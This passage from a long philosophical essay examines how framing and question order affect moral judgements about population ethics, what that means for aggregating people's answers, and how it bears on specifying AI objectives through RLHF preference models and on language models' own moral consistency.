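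We can compare these figures with Demaree-Cotton's by assuming that opinions form a bell curve centred on the line between yes and no. An effect of 0.50 then corresponds to about 60 and 40 per cent agreement under the two framings, and 0.22 to about 54 and 46 per cent. Framing alone would imply an error rate of at least 10 per cent before the correction and 4 per cent after it. On this rough conversion, McDonald and colleagues' uncorrected estimate matches Demaree-Cotton's 20-point average and their corrected estimate is less than half of it, yet they conclude that our moral intuitions are less reliable than she suggests.

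The two sides disagree more about how much error is acceptable. The philosopher Joshua May holds that framing affects only a minority of moral judgements, and only in small ways. An earlier reply to him, *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?* (McDonald, Yin and colleagues, 2019), argues that framing effects would cause trouble even if his estimates were right. The 2021 article adds that the acceptable error rate depends on what is at stake. By that standard, an error rate that is harmless in a seminar on imaginary civilisations might be too high for a government choosing between population policies.

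Neither review contains much evidence about judgements of population size. Of the 243 effects that McDonald and colleagues compared by type of scenario, 207 came from the disease problem or a modified version of it. Demaree-Cotton expects framing to matter less when people hold firm views, feel personally involved or face extreme options, and more when a case is unusual and the answer is hard to see. The choice between A and Z has features of both kinds, since it is remote from anyone's life, but the options are extreme and many people are sure of their answer.

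### Philosophers and framing

Much of the evidence against the Repugnant Conclusion consists of philosophers' own reactions, which would be more reliable if training made people less susceptible to framing effects. In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant answered one version of the disease problem worded in terms of people saved and another worded in terms of people dying. Some versions described a nuclear accident instead of a disease.

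On the first problem, 79 per cent of the philosophers chose the gamble when they read how many would die, compared with 32 per cent when they read how many would be saved. For the other academics, the figures were 83 and 43 per cent. The philosophers' gap was slightly larger, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Their 47-point gap implies that framing alone made at least 23 per cent of their answers wrong.

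The participants also judged two trolley cases. In "Switch", someone saves five people from a runaway boxcar by diverting it onto a track where it kills one. In "Push", someone saves the five by pushing a person in front of it. The two acts were rated equally good or bad by 24 per cent of participants when Switch came first and by 45 per cent when Push came first. Again, the order affected philosophers' ratings about as much as those of the other participants.

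Schwitzgebel and Cushman made half of the participants wait at least 15 seconds before answering and asked them to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. These participants took up to twice as long, but neither effect was smaller among them. The researchers also didn't find smaller effects among philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems or said they already had a stable opinion. Those groups were fairly small, so the researchers could have missed a modest benefit of expertise.

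One could defend the participants by arguing that the two wordings differ in meaning. If "200 people will be saved" means at least 200, and "400 people will die" means at least 400, it is reasonable to prefer the certain option in the first case and the gamble in the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have influenced answers to the second problem in the same way. Instead, those answers moved towards the ones other people gave when they saw the opposite wording first. Participants seem to have carried over their first choice, perhaps because they wanted to be consistent. If so, the wish to be consistent helped to produce an order effect.

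None of these cases involved choosing which people will exist, and the population studies contain hints of a different pattern. The order of Spears's questions about a child's expected happiness seemed to matter mainly to people who did badly on a reasoning test, though the evidence fell just short of statistical significance. Schubert and colleagues recruited some people for their interest in preventing extinction, and most of them judged extinction uniquely bad without any prompt. But they may have chosen that cause because they already held this view, so we can learn little from them about the effects of expertise.

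### Judging what counts

Most of the studies so far asked for a verdict, such as whether an act is right. Some intuitionists, following the British philosopher W. D. Ross, claim only that we can see which facts count for or against an act. They do not rely on intuitive verdicts, because they think we have to work out what to do from all the facts together.

*Intuitions about moral relevance* (Dabbagh, 2021) discusses experiments in which the philosopher James Andow tested whether these judgements are steadier. He asked participants, for example, whether the fact that a bystander will die counts against pushing him in front of the trolley. Framing had little or no effect on most answers, but in some experiments nearly a third of participants disagreed with claims that intuitionists consider self-evident.

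Dabbagh suspected that participants had taken the question to be about what should be done overall. He repeated two of the experiments with both Andow's wording and a clearer version, in which he first asked what the person should do and then whether the death, considered on its own, counted against doing it. Agreement rose from 70 to 90 per cent in the first experiment and from 66 to 87 per cent in the second.

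The second experiment also tested whether the order of the cases mattered. With Andow's wording, 91 per cent of people who saw Switch first agreed that saving five people counts in favour of diverting the trolley, compared with 62 per cent of those who had already judged Push. With the clearer wording, the figures were 95 and 93 per cent, so the gap fell from 29 points to 2. Dabbagh changed the instructions, the statements and the response scale together, so we cannot tell which change made the difference. But the result shows that a judgement can look unstable because people have misunderstood the question.

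The same mistake could explain part of the conflict in Study 3d by Caviola and colleagues. Someone who says it is good for new happy people to exist may mean that their happiness counts in favour of adding them. She may also think that lowering the average counts against adding them, and sometimes matters more. Her verdicts on those cases would then be consistent with her general answer. Researchers could use Dabbagh's method to test this by asking separately whether the newcomers' happiness counts in a population's favour and which population is better overall.

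Spears's study comes closest to testing such judgements in population ethics, because he asked whether facts about a child's life were reasons to have the child. The order of his questions affected the answers, so these judgements were not perfectly stable.

Stable judgements about what counts would also leave open whether A or Z is better. Everyone could agree that the number of good lives favours Z and the quality of lives favours A, and still rank the two populations differently. To agree on a ranking, they would have to agree on how to weigh number against quality, and the average and total views do this differently.

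### Conflicting intuitions that do not change

A different account explains framing effects without assuming that anyone's intuitions are unstable. Knobe (2025), in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, observes that psychologists once grouped framing with social priming, the supposed power of small changes in someone's surroundings, such as a dirty desk, to alter their moral judgements. Many priming findings failed to replicate, whereas framing effects have held up well. He concludes that framing effects need an explanation that does not treat moral judgement as easily swayed.

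Knobe finds that he has three intuitions about the disease problem:

- the certain option is correct when the problem is about people saved;
- the gamble is correct when it is about people dying;
- the correct answer cannot differ between the two.

The three intuitions cannot all be true, but he has all of them at once, and knowing that they conflict does not make any of them go away. He compares this to a visual illusion that persists after we learn that it is an illusion. On this account, the wording affects which intuition a person reports, but she has the others whatever the wording.

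This fits Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results. If the intuitions are always there, we should not expect a 15-second delay or a doctorate in philosophy to remove them. But being stable does not make the intuitions more accurate. At least one of Knobe's three intuitions must be false, and a gap between two groups implies the same minimum error whether people waver or have steady intuitions that conflict.

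We might look for the mistake differently when intuitions conflict than when they are unstable. Knobe (2021), in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations*, notes that philosophers usually treat instability as a reason to distrust the whole method of taking intuitions as evidence. When intuitions conflict, researchers can study the psychological process behind each one. If one process turns out to involve a mistake, we have a reason to discount that intuition and keep the other. Knobe leaves open whether this kind of argument works.

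The two accounts make different predictions. If the conflict is stable, people who read the same description again months later should mostly give the same answer, and people who see two equivalent descriptions side by side should still feel drawn to both answers. None of the population experiments described so far retested the same people months later.

### What the population studies show

The table sorts the main findings by what they imply about error. Each percentage is half the gap between groups. Reading it as an error rate assumes that each question has one correct answer, but someone who doubts that there are moral truths can read it as a rate of inconsistency.

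| Finding | What differed | Implication |
|---|---|---|
| 16% find extinction uniquely bad, or 33% after a reminder of the long-term consequences (Schubert and colleagues) | mention of facts that most people know | at least 8% error, if participants already knew them |
| 80% or 68% think that both good and bad lives matter (Spears) | order of questions | at least 6% error, if the gap is not chance |
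| Reflection favours the greater total (Study 3c) | instructions about how to answer | some error if verdicts changed, but no rate |
| 27% and 35% favour different views in general and in cases (Study 3d) | principle or case | conflict, if participants read both questions as about whole populations |
| Accepting each step from A to Z but not the conclusion | pairs of populations | conflict, for anyone who does this |
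| Suffering counts for more in a whole world than in an added person (Studies 1 and 2) | task, and the people answering | neither, since nobody answered both |
| Ratings fall as happy populations grow (Study 3a) | number of people | neither |

The minimum error for order effects applies even when people had a good reason to change their answers. If the first question helped people see the second more clearly, those who answered in the other order did not have that help and may have made a mistake.

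We can't calculate a rate from Study 3c because Caviola and colleagues reported average ratings. Reflection may have led some participants to cross the midpoint, reversing their verdict, and made others more or less sure of the verdict they already held. A change in confidence doesn't count as an error here, but it matters to anyone who gives stronger intuitions more weight. Reporting how many people fell on each side of the midpoint under each instruction would distinguish reversals from changes in confidence.

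Like Study 3a, most of the redescriptions of Z change the population that readers are judging. The proposed test of wording, which changes only the phrase about welfare in Parfit's sentence, would give an error rate for the Repugnant Conclusion itself, but none of the studies described here includes such a test.

### The repugnance and the premises

If framing effects mean that moral intuitions need support, this applies both to the premises of the argument for the Repugnant Conclusion and to the reaction against that conclusion. A philosopher cannot dismiss the reaction as an unsupported intuition and then accept dominance addition because it seems obvious. She can still claim that the premises are better supported. Huemer, for instance, gives two separate arguments for transitivity and thinks the preference for A has little support of this kind. But his arguments eventually rest on other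 intuitions too, so she would have to compare how well supported each side is.

Instability can affect one side of a conflict much more than the other. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, the rating of Switch on a seven-point scale rose from 3.2 when it came first to 4.2 when it came second, while the rating of Push moved only from 5.5 to 5.2. If the preference for A over Z were similarly stable while agreement with dominance addition varied, that would be a reason to doubt dominance addition.

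The evidence is patchy. Schoenegger and Grodeck found an order effect for utilitarianism but not for the Pareto principle. Their participants' readiness to give up principles shows only which judgements they preferred to keep. None of the experiments described so far reworded both the premises and the choice between A and Z without changing their meaning. We don't yet have evidence that judgements about either one are less stable than judgements about the other.

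Even equal instability would weaken the argument more than the judgement that A is better than Z, because the argument depends on all three premises. If each premise independently has a 10 per cent chance of being false, the probability that all three are true is about 73 per cent. The judgement that A is better than Z, with the same chance of being false, would be 90 per cent likely to be true.

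But these figures cannot all be right. If the premises are true, Z is better than A, so the two probabilities cannot add up to more than 100 per cent. Anyone who accepts all three premises and also judges that A is better is wrong about at least one of the four, an error rate of at least 25 per cent, even if her answers never change with the wording or order of the questions. That is more error than any framing effect in the table implies. Rewording the questions would help her find the mistake only if one of the four beliefs proved much easier to shift than the others.

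## Combining judgements that depend on the frame

A person who discovers that her beliefs conflict can revise them, but a survey or vote has to combine many people's answers into a single ranking. The wording of the questions can determine which ranking results.

In a hypothetical example, 100 people compare two arbitrary populations, A and B. Researchers can word the choice in two equivalent ways.

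| People | First wording | Second wording |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | A |
| 30 | B | B |
| 30 | A | B |
| Result | A wins 70–30 | B wins 60–40 |

A larger sample reduces sampling error but not the effect of the wording. In random samples from a public divided in this way, each percentage has a margin of error of 9 to 10 points with 100 people and about 1 point with 10,000. With the larger sample, a researcher who used only the first wording would become almost certain that 70 per cent of the public prefer A, while one who used only the second would become almost certain that 40 per cent do.

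### Independent errors and shared errors

Collecting more answers does help if people make their mistakes independently. The French mathematician Condorcet proved a theorem about this in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes it for a group voting between two options, one of which is correct. If each voter has the same probability of being right, greater than one half, and voters are right or wrong independently of each other, the probability that the majority is right rises with the number of voters and approaches 100 per cent. If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority of 11 voters is right about 75 per cent of the time and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent.

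Suppose that A is better than B, and that researchers choose one wording for everybody by tossing a coin. A person is right 70 per cent of the time with the first wording and 40 per cent with the second, so 55 per cent overall. A majority of 1,001 such people is almost always right with the first wording and almost always wrong with the second, so it is right only about half the time, slightly less often than a single person chosen at random. If people's errors were independent, the majority would be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

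Even when nobody influences anybody else, as in this example, voters' errors can be correlated because the same thing affects them all, such as misleading evidence, shared concepts, or heat and noise in the room. A secret ballot stops one vote from influencing another, but it does not remove these common causes.

We could try to restore independence by applying the theorem only to people who have read the same wording. But the theorem then requires each person to be right more than half the time with every wording, and with the second wording they are right only 40 per cent of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a general tension. As we hold more of the common causes fixed, independence becomes more plausible, but it also becomes more plausible that we have fixed circumstances in which most people go wrong.

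Judgements can also have common causes other than wording. If Broome and Huemer are right about large numbers, nearly everyone who compares Parfit's two populations makes the same mistake. They would make it under every wording, so comparing wordings would not reveal it.

### Three consistent people

A group whose members show no framing effects can still fail to produce a coherent ranking. Suppose three people who all accept transitivity judge the two-step argument from A to Z through A+, where A is again Parfit's population of excellent lives. One holds the total view and another the average view. The third is a perfectionist who likes A+ because it keeps all the excellent lives, and puts Z last because it has none.

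| Person | Is A+ better than A? | Is Z better than A+? | Is Z better than A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | yes | yes | yes |
| Perfectionist | yes | no | no |
| Average view | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each person is consistent, but the majority accepts both steps and rejects the conclusion. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, traces it to a problem about courts. Two of three judges may find that a contract forbade an action, and two may find that the defendant did it, although only one judge finds both and so holds the defendant liable.

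The group can vote on the premises and accept what follows, which ranks Z above A even though two of its three members judge otherwise. Or it can vote only on the conclusion and rank A above Z, but then it can't consistently explain its verdict without rejecting a step that most members accept. Requiring more than a two-thirds majority would avoid the contradiction here only by leaving all three comparisons undecided.

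The problem is not peculiar to majority voting. List and the philosopher Philip Pettit proved that no rule can meet four conditions when the group has to judge two separate propositions and their conjunction, such as whether the first step is an improvement, whether the second is, and whether both are. The conditions are that the rule:

- works for every combination of consistent and complete individual judgements;
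- always gives the group consistent and complete judgements;
- decides each proposition only from people's judgements about that proposition, by the same standard for all of them;
- gives everyone equal weight.

If the group votes on one comparison at a time and treats each result as binding, the order of the votes determines the ranking. Voting on A against A+ and then on A+ against Z gives the ranking Z, A+, A. Voting on A against Z and then on A against A+ gives A+, A, Z. Voting on A against Z and then on A+ against Z gives A, Z, A+. These are the rankings of the three members, so whoever sets the order can choose whose ranking the group adopts.

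A single person can be in the same position. *Framing as path-dependence* presents a proof that, under certain conditions, someone's decisions can depend on the order in which she considers a set of propositions if and only if her initial dispositions are implicitly inconsistent. Someone inclined to accept both steps and also to rank A above Z has inconsistent dispositions. If she accepts the steps first, she ends up accepting the Repugnant Conclusion, but if she first judges that A is better than Z, she has to reject one of the steps.

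### Counting only what holds in every frame

One way to deal with framing effects is to ignore any preference that depends on the frame. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) do this by saying that a person unambiguously chooses x over y if she never chooses y when x is available, whatever the frame and whatever else is on offer. In the invented example, 40 people unambiguously choose A over B, 30 unambiguously choose B over A, and the remaining 30 do neither. If we count heads, A wins 40–30, but the count leaves out 30% of the group.

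Researchers usually ask each person a question only once, so they cannot see who belongs to which group. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show how to estimate the groups' sizes, provided that researchers assign the wordings at random and no one reacts to them in the opposite way from everybody else. The first wording favours A, so the 30 per cent who choose B under it would also choose B under the second. Likewise, the 40 per cent who choose A under the second wording would also choose A under the first. Together they make up the 70 per cent who are consistent, of whom 40/70, or about 57 per cent, prefer A.

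The same totals could also arise if some people react the opposite way. For example, 30 people might always choose A, 20 always choose B, 40 follow the wording and 10 go against it. A still gets 70 votes under the first wording and 40 under the second, but now 60 per cent of the consistent people prefer A. Goldin and Reck prove that ignoring people who go against the wording always pulls the estimate towards 50 per cent, so a majority for A among the consistent people is at least as large as estimated.

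The preferences of the whole group are harder to determine. If the 30 people who follow the wording have a preference that their answers don't reveal, support for A in the whole group could be from 40 to 70 per cent. If some people may react to the wording in the opposite way, the range widens to 10 to 100 per cent. Both ranges include 50 per cent, so we can't tell which population the majority prefers.

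People who answer consistently across frames may also differ from the rest in what they prefer. In data on a workplace pension, Goldin and Reck found that employees whose enrolment depended on the default were more likely than others to prefer being enrolled. Leaving them out would have understated support for the pension. For population judgements, if consistent answers come mainly from good reasoners, as Spears's results tentatively suggest, a rule that counted only those answers would give good reasoners extra weight.

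Frame-robust preferences are also incomplete in a way that affects the argument from A to Z. The woman in the earlier example chooses A+ over A but switches to A once Z becomes available. Suppose that, when she has only two options, she also chooses Z over A+ and A over Z. She never chooses Z when she could have A, or A+ when she could have Z, so she unambiguously ranks A above Z and Z above A+. But she does not unambiguously rank A above A+, because she chose A+ when those were the only two options. Her unambiguous ranking is therefore not transitive, but Bernheim and Rangel prove that such a ranking never contains a cycle, provided that we know what the person would choose from every finite set of options. A planner who follows it cannot go from A to Z and back to A by a series of unambiguous improvements.

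Testing more frames can only remove comparisons from the relation, because a preference is dropped once any wording reverses it. After enough testing, very few comparisons might remain. The method also requires distinguishing frames from features of the options. If every detail of a question counted as part of the options, no two questions would offer the same choice, and no answer could guide any other decision.

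Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would change if somebody else made the choice on the person's behalf. Whether the lives in Z are drab or full of highs and lows would not change, so it is a feature of the population. The time the respondent had to think is part of her own act of choosing and would change, so it can count as a frame. Bernheim and Rangel accept that other researchers may classify features differently.

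### Choosing one frame

Treating one wording as authoritative gives a complete answer. If we choose the first, A wins 70–30. But the choice of wording determines the result, so we have to justify that choice without appealing to the result.

The best defence for relying on one version of a question is evidence that people misunderstood the other. Bernheim and Rangel imagine someone who chooses x when he hears the options described and y when part of the description is in writing. If we learn that the room was too dark to read in, we should go by his choice of x. We also have good reason to set aside the answers of people in Study 3c who took level 0 for extreme unhappiness, since they were judging different populations from the ones described. If Ryberg and Tännsjö are right that readers of "barely worth living" imagine lives that are not worth living, we have a reason to prefer another wording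 of Parfit's claim.

This defence doesn't help when people understand both versions, as most readers of the disease problem presumably do. Where defaults or the order of options affect choices, Goldin and Reck see little reason to think that any frame leads everyone to choose what they prefer. Asking people which wording they would like us to use may not settle the matter, because their answer could depend on how we word that question. Bernheim and Rangel argue that there is no natural point at which to stop looking for a higher-level choice to settle each disagreement. We also can't pick the frame in which choices are most coherent, because any choice is coherent on its own.

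### Preferences after reflection

The economist John Harsanyi proposed counting the preferences people would have if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned as carefully as possible. Philosophers sometimes call these corrected preferences "laundered". The proposal explains why we should ignore an answer from someone who misread the scale, but it does not permanently exclude the 30 people whose answers follow the wording. A has a majority if at least 11 of them would settle on A after reflection, and B has one if at least 21 would settle on B.

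The proposal assumes that each person, on reflection, would reach the same answer whichever frame she started with. People may still disagree with one another, since a vote can deal with that. The evidence casts doubt on this assumption. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study, a short delay did not reduce framing effects, though longer reflection might, and on Knobe's account people keep their conflicting intuitions even after noticing the conflict. Someone whose dispositions are implicitly inconsistent may reason carefully and still end up with a ranking that depends on which question she considered first.

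Researchers could also try to infer the reflective preferences of people who follow the wording from the answers of people who don't. Goldin and Reck describe one method, which assumes that among people who are alike in observable respects, those affected by the frame have the same distribution of preferences as those who are not. Suppose that 30 of the 100 people have studied philosophy, and all of them always choose A. Among the other 70, 10 always choose A, 30 always choose B, and 30 follow the wording. Only a quarter of the consistent non-philosophers choose A, so we infer that a quarter of the 30 who follow the wording would prefer A. Total support for A is then 47.5 per cent, and B wins, even though A leads 40–30 among consistent people.

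The assumption behind this inference is hard to check. People may be consistent because they care more about the outcome, and those who care most may prefer A or B for reasons unrelated to philosophical training.

Goldin and Reck also suggest varying something, such as time pressure, that changes how susceptible people are to the frame without changing what they prefer. The instructions to answer from the gut or to reflect may not meet this condition. If they affected only susceptibility, they should make no difference where there is no framing effect, but in Study 3c they shifted people's answers although everyone read the same descriptions. Either the shared descriptions were themselves influencing people, or the instructions changed more than susceptibility to framing.

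### Averaging over wordings

If each person receives one of the two wordings at random, A gets 55 votes out of 100 on average. The errors from wording are now independent, so a larger sample makes the result more stable. But the result would be just as stable if B were the better population. It also depends on how often researchers use each wording. If a share *s* of people receive the first wording, A gets 40 + 30*s* per cent of the vote and wins only when *s* is greater than one third.

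There is no obvious list of wordings to average over. If a researcher collects four descriptions and three of them produce the same result as the second wording, A averages 47.5 per cent and loses. Someone who wants B to win can keep adding paraphrases of the second wording until B has the higher average.

Even an equal mix biases the result predictably. Goldin and Reck point out that randomising between two wordings of a referendum moves the result towards 50 per cent, because the people who follow the wording divide equally between the two sides. Suppose 50 people always vote yes, 20 always vote no, and 30 vote yes under only one wording. About 71 per cent of the consistent voters are in favour, but the expected result is 65 per cent, so the referendum would fail if it needed a two-thirds majority.

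### A vote as a procedure

So far, this section has treated people's answers as evidence, either of which population is better or of what people really prefer. A community might instead vote because it has to decide something and its members have a right to take part. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann contrast this purely procedural conception of democracy with the conception that jury theorems require, which assumes that one option is correct independently of the vote. On the procedural conception, a 70–30 vote can settle what the community does even if another wording would have reversed the result.

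However, the result no longer supports any claim about A and B. A philosopher could not cite it against the total view, just as she could not cite the result of a fair lottery. Someone must also still choose the ballot question and the order of the votes, and people can reasonably object if one side does so. Printing both wordings, or letting each side write one, would make the vote fairer, whether or not it made the result more accurate.

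Deliberation lets people hear both descriptions and the arguments behind them, which may correct misunderstandings. But it also exposes everyone to the same speakers, so a persuasive mistake can spread through the whole group. If the group agrees at the end, that may be a good reason to act, but it is weaker evidence that its judgement is correct than the same agreement among people who reached it separately.

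### How much a wrong choice costs

A large framing effect may do little harm. Manski and Sheshinski (2023), in *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*, measure the harm from bad choices by multiplying the loss from each inferior option by the probability that people choose it. A wording that leads 30 per cent of people to choose an option worse by 1 unit causes an average loss of 0.3 units, while one that leads 3 per cent to choose an option worse by 100 units causes an average loss of 3 units.

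Manski and Sheshinski apply this to Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. Both programmes have an expected 200 survivors out of 600. Someone who cares only about the expected number is indifferent between them and loses nothing by choosing either. She could choose differently under the two wordings without making a mistake, so the minimum error rates calculated earlier would not apply to her. Manski and Sheshinski do not claim that the participants were like this, only that the percentages choosing each programme do not show how much anyone would lose.

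How much harm a framing effect on population judgements does depends on which theory is true. In Study 3b, the two civilisations had equal total happiness, so on the total view choosing the smaller one lost no welfare, however strongly people preferred it. When Z has 2 trillion people at +1, choosing A instead loses 1 trillion units of welfare on the total view. On a critical-level view with the level set at 5, choosing Z instead of A loses 8.95 trillion. We therefore cannot calculate the harm done by a misleading wording without first taking a position on the question people were asked to judge.

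### Welfare and opinions about welfare

A population axiology combines the welfare of the people in a population, while a survey comparing two populations combines the opinions of respondents who usually belong to neither, so a flaw in one need not be a flaw in the other. If respondents disagree about A and Z, or change their minds with the wording, the welfare of the people in A and Z doesn't change, and neither does the ranking under the total view.

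Judgements about populations are easy to confuse with choices about one's own life because economists often use people's choices as a guide to their welfare. When an employee decides whether to join a pension scheme, her choice concerns her own future, and there is a case for respecting it even if others think it unwise. Bernheim and Rangel designed their relation so that it never overrules a choice that they count as relevant. The case for respecting a choice is much weaker when someone chooses between two civilisations she will never belong to. We would need a different reason to respect her opinion, such as her right to a say in collective decisions or the likelihood that she is correct.

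Allanson and Robson combine both kinds of information. The welfare function they fitted to each participant's choices combines the health of imaginary people, and the percentages they report combine the participants' opinions about how to do this. A finding that most participants give weight to total health describes only those opinions.

If the thought of a world like Z distresses someone, her life goes worse, and the total view counts that. But she does not benefit from A coming about merely because she judges A to be better. Counting her judgement as well as her distress would give her extra weight for holding a view about other people's lives.

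In most collective decisions, the people affected can in principle take part. In population ethics, some of them will exist only if the decision goes a certain way. Suppose A and Z have no members in common, and everyone prefers existing to not existing. If we ask the people affected after the choice is made, they will unanimously approve of whichever population we created, whether it is A, with 10 billion members, or Z, with 2 trillion.

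We might ask existing people to vote on behalf of possible ones, but their answers would again be opinions about other people's welfare and could depend on the wording. If we instead gave every possible member of either population a vote, Z would beat A by 200 to 1. But 20 billion people at +1 would also beat A, by 2 to 1, although their total welfare is only one fiftieth of A's. Weighting each vote by the welfare the voter stands to gain would put A ahead of the 20 billion, but it would simply reproduce the total view's ranking.

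## Using population judgements to specify what an AI system should value

Value specification means stating the objective that an AI system should pursue, or letting the system learn it from people's answers. The objective needs to include a view about population size only when the system compares futures with different numbers of people. If every option contains the same number, the total, average and critical-level views agree, because each favours the option with the higher average wellbeing. The choice between these views therefore doesn't affect software that assigns a fixed group of patients to treatments, but it can affect software that compares climate policies over two centuries, since the policies could lead to different numbers of births.

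A designer can commit an AI system to a view in population ethics without noticing. An objective that adds up the welfare of everyone who will ever live assumes the total view, and one that averages it assumes the average view. If the designer instead asks the public which population is better, the wording of the question can determine the objective.

### Eckersley's case against a single objective

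The Australian computer scientist Peter Eckersley argued in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2018) that the theorems of population ethics are a practical problem for AI. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Most machine-learning systems pursue an objective function, which scores every outcome and so ranks each one against every other.
2. Decisions about human lives involve several independent goals that cannot be reduced to one another.
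3. The impossibility theorems appear to show that no formal ranking of populations respects all our strong ethical intuitions.
4. A system with a fixed objective function will therefore violate some of those intuitions, and nothing in the objective will mark those cases as doubtful.
5. So systems that make high-stakes decisions about people should not have objective functions in the strict sense.

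He proposes uncertain objectives instead, in one of two forms. The first is a partial order, which leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. Suppose a system ranks one population above another only when the total view, the average view and a critical level of 5 all agree. In the two-step argument from A to Z, all three views put Z above A+, so the system does too. They disagree about how A compares with Z and with A+, so the system leaves both pairs unranked and has to ask somebody.

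The second form assigns probabilities to complete rankings. Every complete ranking is transitive, so at least one of three claims is false under it: that A+ is better than A, that Z is better than A+, and that A is better than Z. The probabilities that each claim is false therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them must be a third or more. When *n* claims form a cycle like this, at least one of them must have a probability of 1/*n* or more of being false. Eckersley uses such bounds to turn impossibility theorems into theorems about how uncertain a system has to be.

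Sakamoto observes that undesirable conclusions arise easily even in fairly small populations, so population judgements could matter for a hospital's software even if it never has to choose between A and Z. For example, a policy on funding fertility treatment affects far fewer people than Z contains, but it still changes how many people exist.

A designer who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion can give a system the total view without contradicting herself. The theorems show that she has to give something up, and she has chosen to give up the requirement that the Repugnant Conclusion be avoided. To persuade her, Eckersley would need to argue that she might be mistaken, or appeal to the people affected who disagree with her.

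A system with uncertain objectives also needs a rule for acting on them. Suppose it gives equal probability to three rankings, from best to worst: Z, A+, A (the total view); A+, A, Z (the perfectionist view); and A, Z, A+ (the average view). Each of the three claims above then has a probability of two-thirds. A system that always preferred the population that is probably better would go from A to A+, from A+ to Z, and back to A. Maximising expected value would avoid this cycle, but only if the differences between populations under each view could be measured on a common scale. The system would also be ranking everything by a single function, so at any given time it would again have a fixed objective, though that objective could change as it learned more.

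The partial order avoids cycles, but a system that may make any change it does not rank as worse could still end up with a plan it ranks below the one it started with. It could switch from a plan leading to Z to one leading to A, and then to one leading to A+, which it ranks below Z. It could avoid this by refusing anything worse than an option it had already given up, but it would then have to keep track of its past choices.

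### Learning a score from comparisons

Developers could avoid choosing an axiology by having the system learn from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, as *Position* (2026) describes it, raters compare a language model's responses, and training then makes responses like the preferred ones more likely. The usual method of turning such comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It assigns each option a score *r* and assumes that:

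- P(A chosen over B) = 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Allanson and Robson used a curve of the same shape to model whether participants would create a second group. If people choose A in *k* of *n* comparisons, the best-fitting model gives A a *k*/*n* probability of being chosen, so the gap between the scores is ln(*k*/(*n* − *k*)). The table applies this to the earlier example of 100 people, in which A wins under one wording and loses under the other.

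| Wording | Share choosing A | Fitted gap, r_A − r_B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | +0.85 |
| Second | 40% | −0.41 |
| Half first, half second | 55% | +0.20 |
| One quarter first, three quarters second | 47.5% | −0.10 |

A system trained on the third row would favour A, and one trained on the fourth would favour B. With 10,000 answers split equally between the wordings, the standard error of the gap is only about 0.02, so the data would seem to clearly show that A is better.

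*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the model's assumptions. Preferences are transitive, a single number determines them, only the difference between two scores matters, and answers are independent across pairs, with no effects from individual raters. The guide adds that real data often violate these assumptions. The wording of population questions affects the answers, but the model has no term for wording.

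Developers could record the wording and fit a separate score for each version, +0.85 for one and −0.41 for the other. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) recommends making this kind of hidden context explicit. When context stays hidden, the standard method implicitly applies the Borda rule, which ranks each option by how well it does on average against the others. Recording the wording removes the hidden averaging, but someone must still decide which score the system should use.

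Even if every question had a single, fixed wording, the choice of which pairs to ask about could determine the result. Suppose people are divided equally among the three rankings in the previous example. Two-thirds of them prefer A+ to A, two-thirds prefer Z to A+, and two-thirds prefer A to Z. If researchers ask about each pair equally often, the model gives all three populations the same score. Changing the mix changes the scores:

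| Pair asked about four times as often as each of the others | A | A+ | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and Z | +0.23 | 0 | −0.23 |
| A and A+ | −0.23 | +0.23 | 0 |

The first mix puts A above Z and the second puts Z above A, though nobody has changed their mind. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves the general result that whenever a Bradley–Terry model cannot reproduce people's preferences exactly, the best-fitting scores depend on how often each option is compared.

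According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), this kind of training can act as a hidden social welfare function, a rule for combining people's preferences that nobody explicitly chose. It can also give raters a reason to misreport their preferences. Direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model without first fitting a separate score, has the same problem.

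### Framing effects in language models' own judgements

Developers also use language models as judges, and people ask them for moral advice. Replacing human verdicts with a model's would help if the model's were more stable, but the evidence so far suggests they are not.

In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) wrote two versions of each of 218 dilemmas. In one, a driver has hit a deer, and a friend will end its suffering if the driver tells him to. In the other, the friend is about to kill the deer unless the driver stops him. A model that answers "no" both times lets the deer suffer in the first version and die in the second. Eight models answered "no" both times in 6 to 55 per cent of dilemmas, averaging 30 per cent. Five further models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, did so in 6 to 25 per cent.

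These rates overstate the problem for ordinary dilemmas, because the researchers selected cases in which a language model gave conflicting answers when told to reason from different ethical theories. In the dilemmas they left out, the eight models' rate of choosing inaction both times was only about 12 per cent.

The two versions also differ in a way that matters on some consistent theories. Someone who thinks that stopping others and giving orders both need special justification could reasonably answer "no" to both. The difference between acting and refraining is therefore substantive by the test used here for framing effects, although a utilitarian would ignore it. Lee and colleagues say that their measure does not imply that either action or inaction is morally better.

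They also tried four ways of making the eight models more consistent.

| Instruction | Inaction both times | Action both times | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 30.0% | 6.2% | 63.7% |
| Reason step by step | 14.0% | 14.3% | 71.7% |
| State a moral principle first | 20.7% | 11.1% | 68.2% |
| Argue against your first answer | 40.4% | 5.3% | 54.3% |
| Imagine the case with the default reversed | 56.7% | 1.3% | 42.0% |

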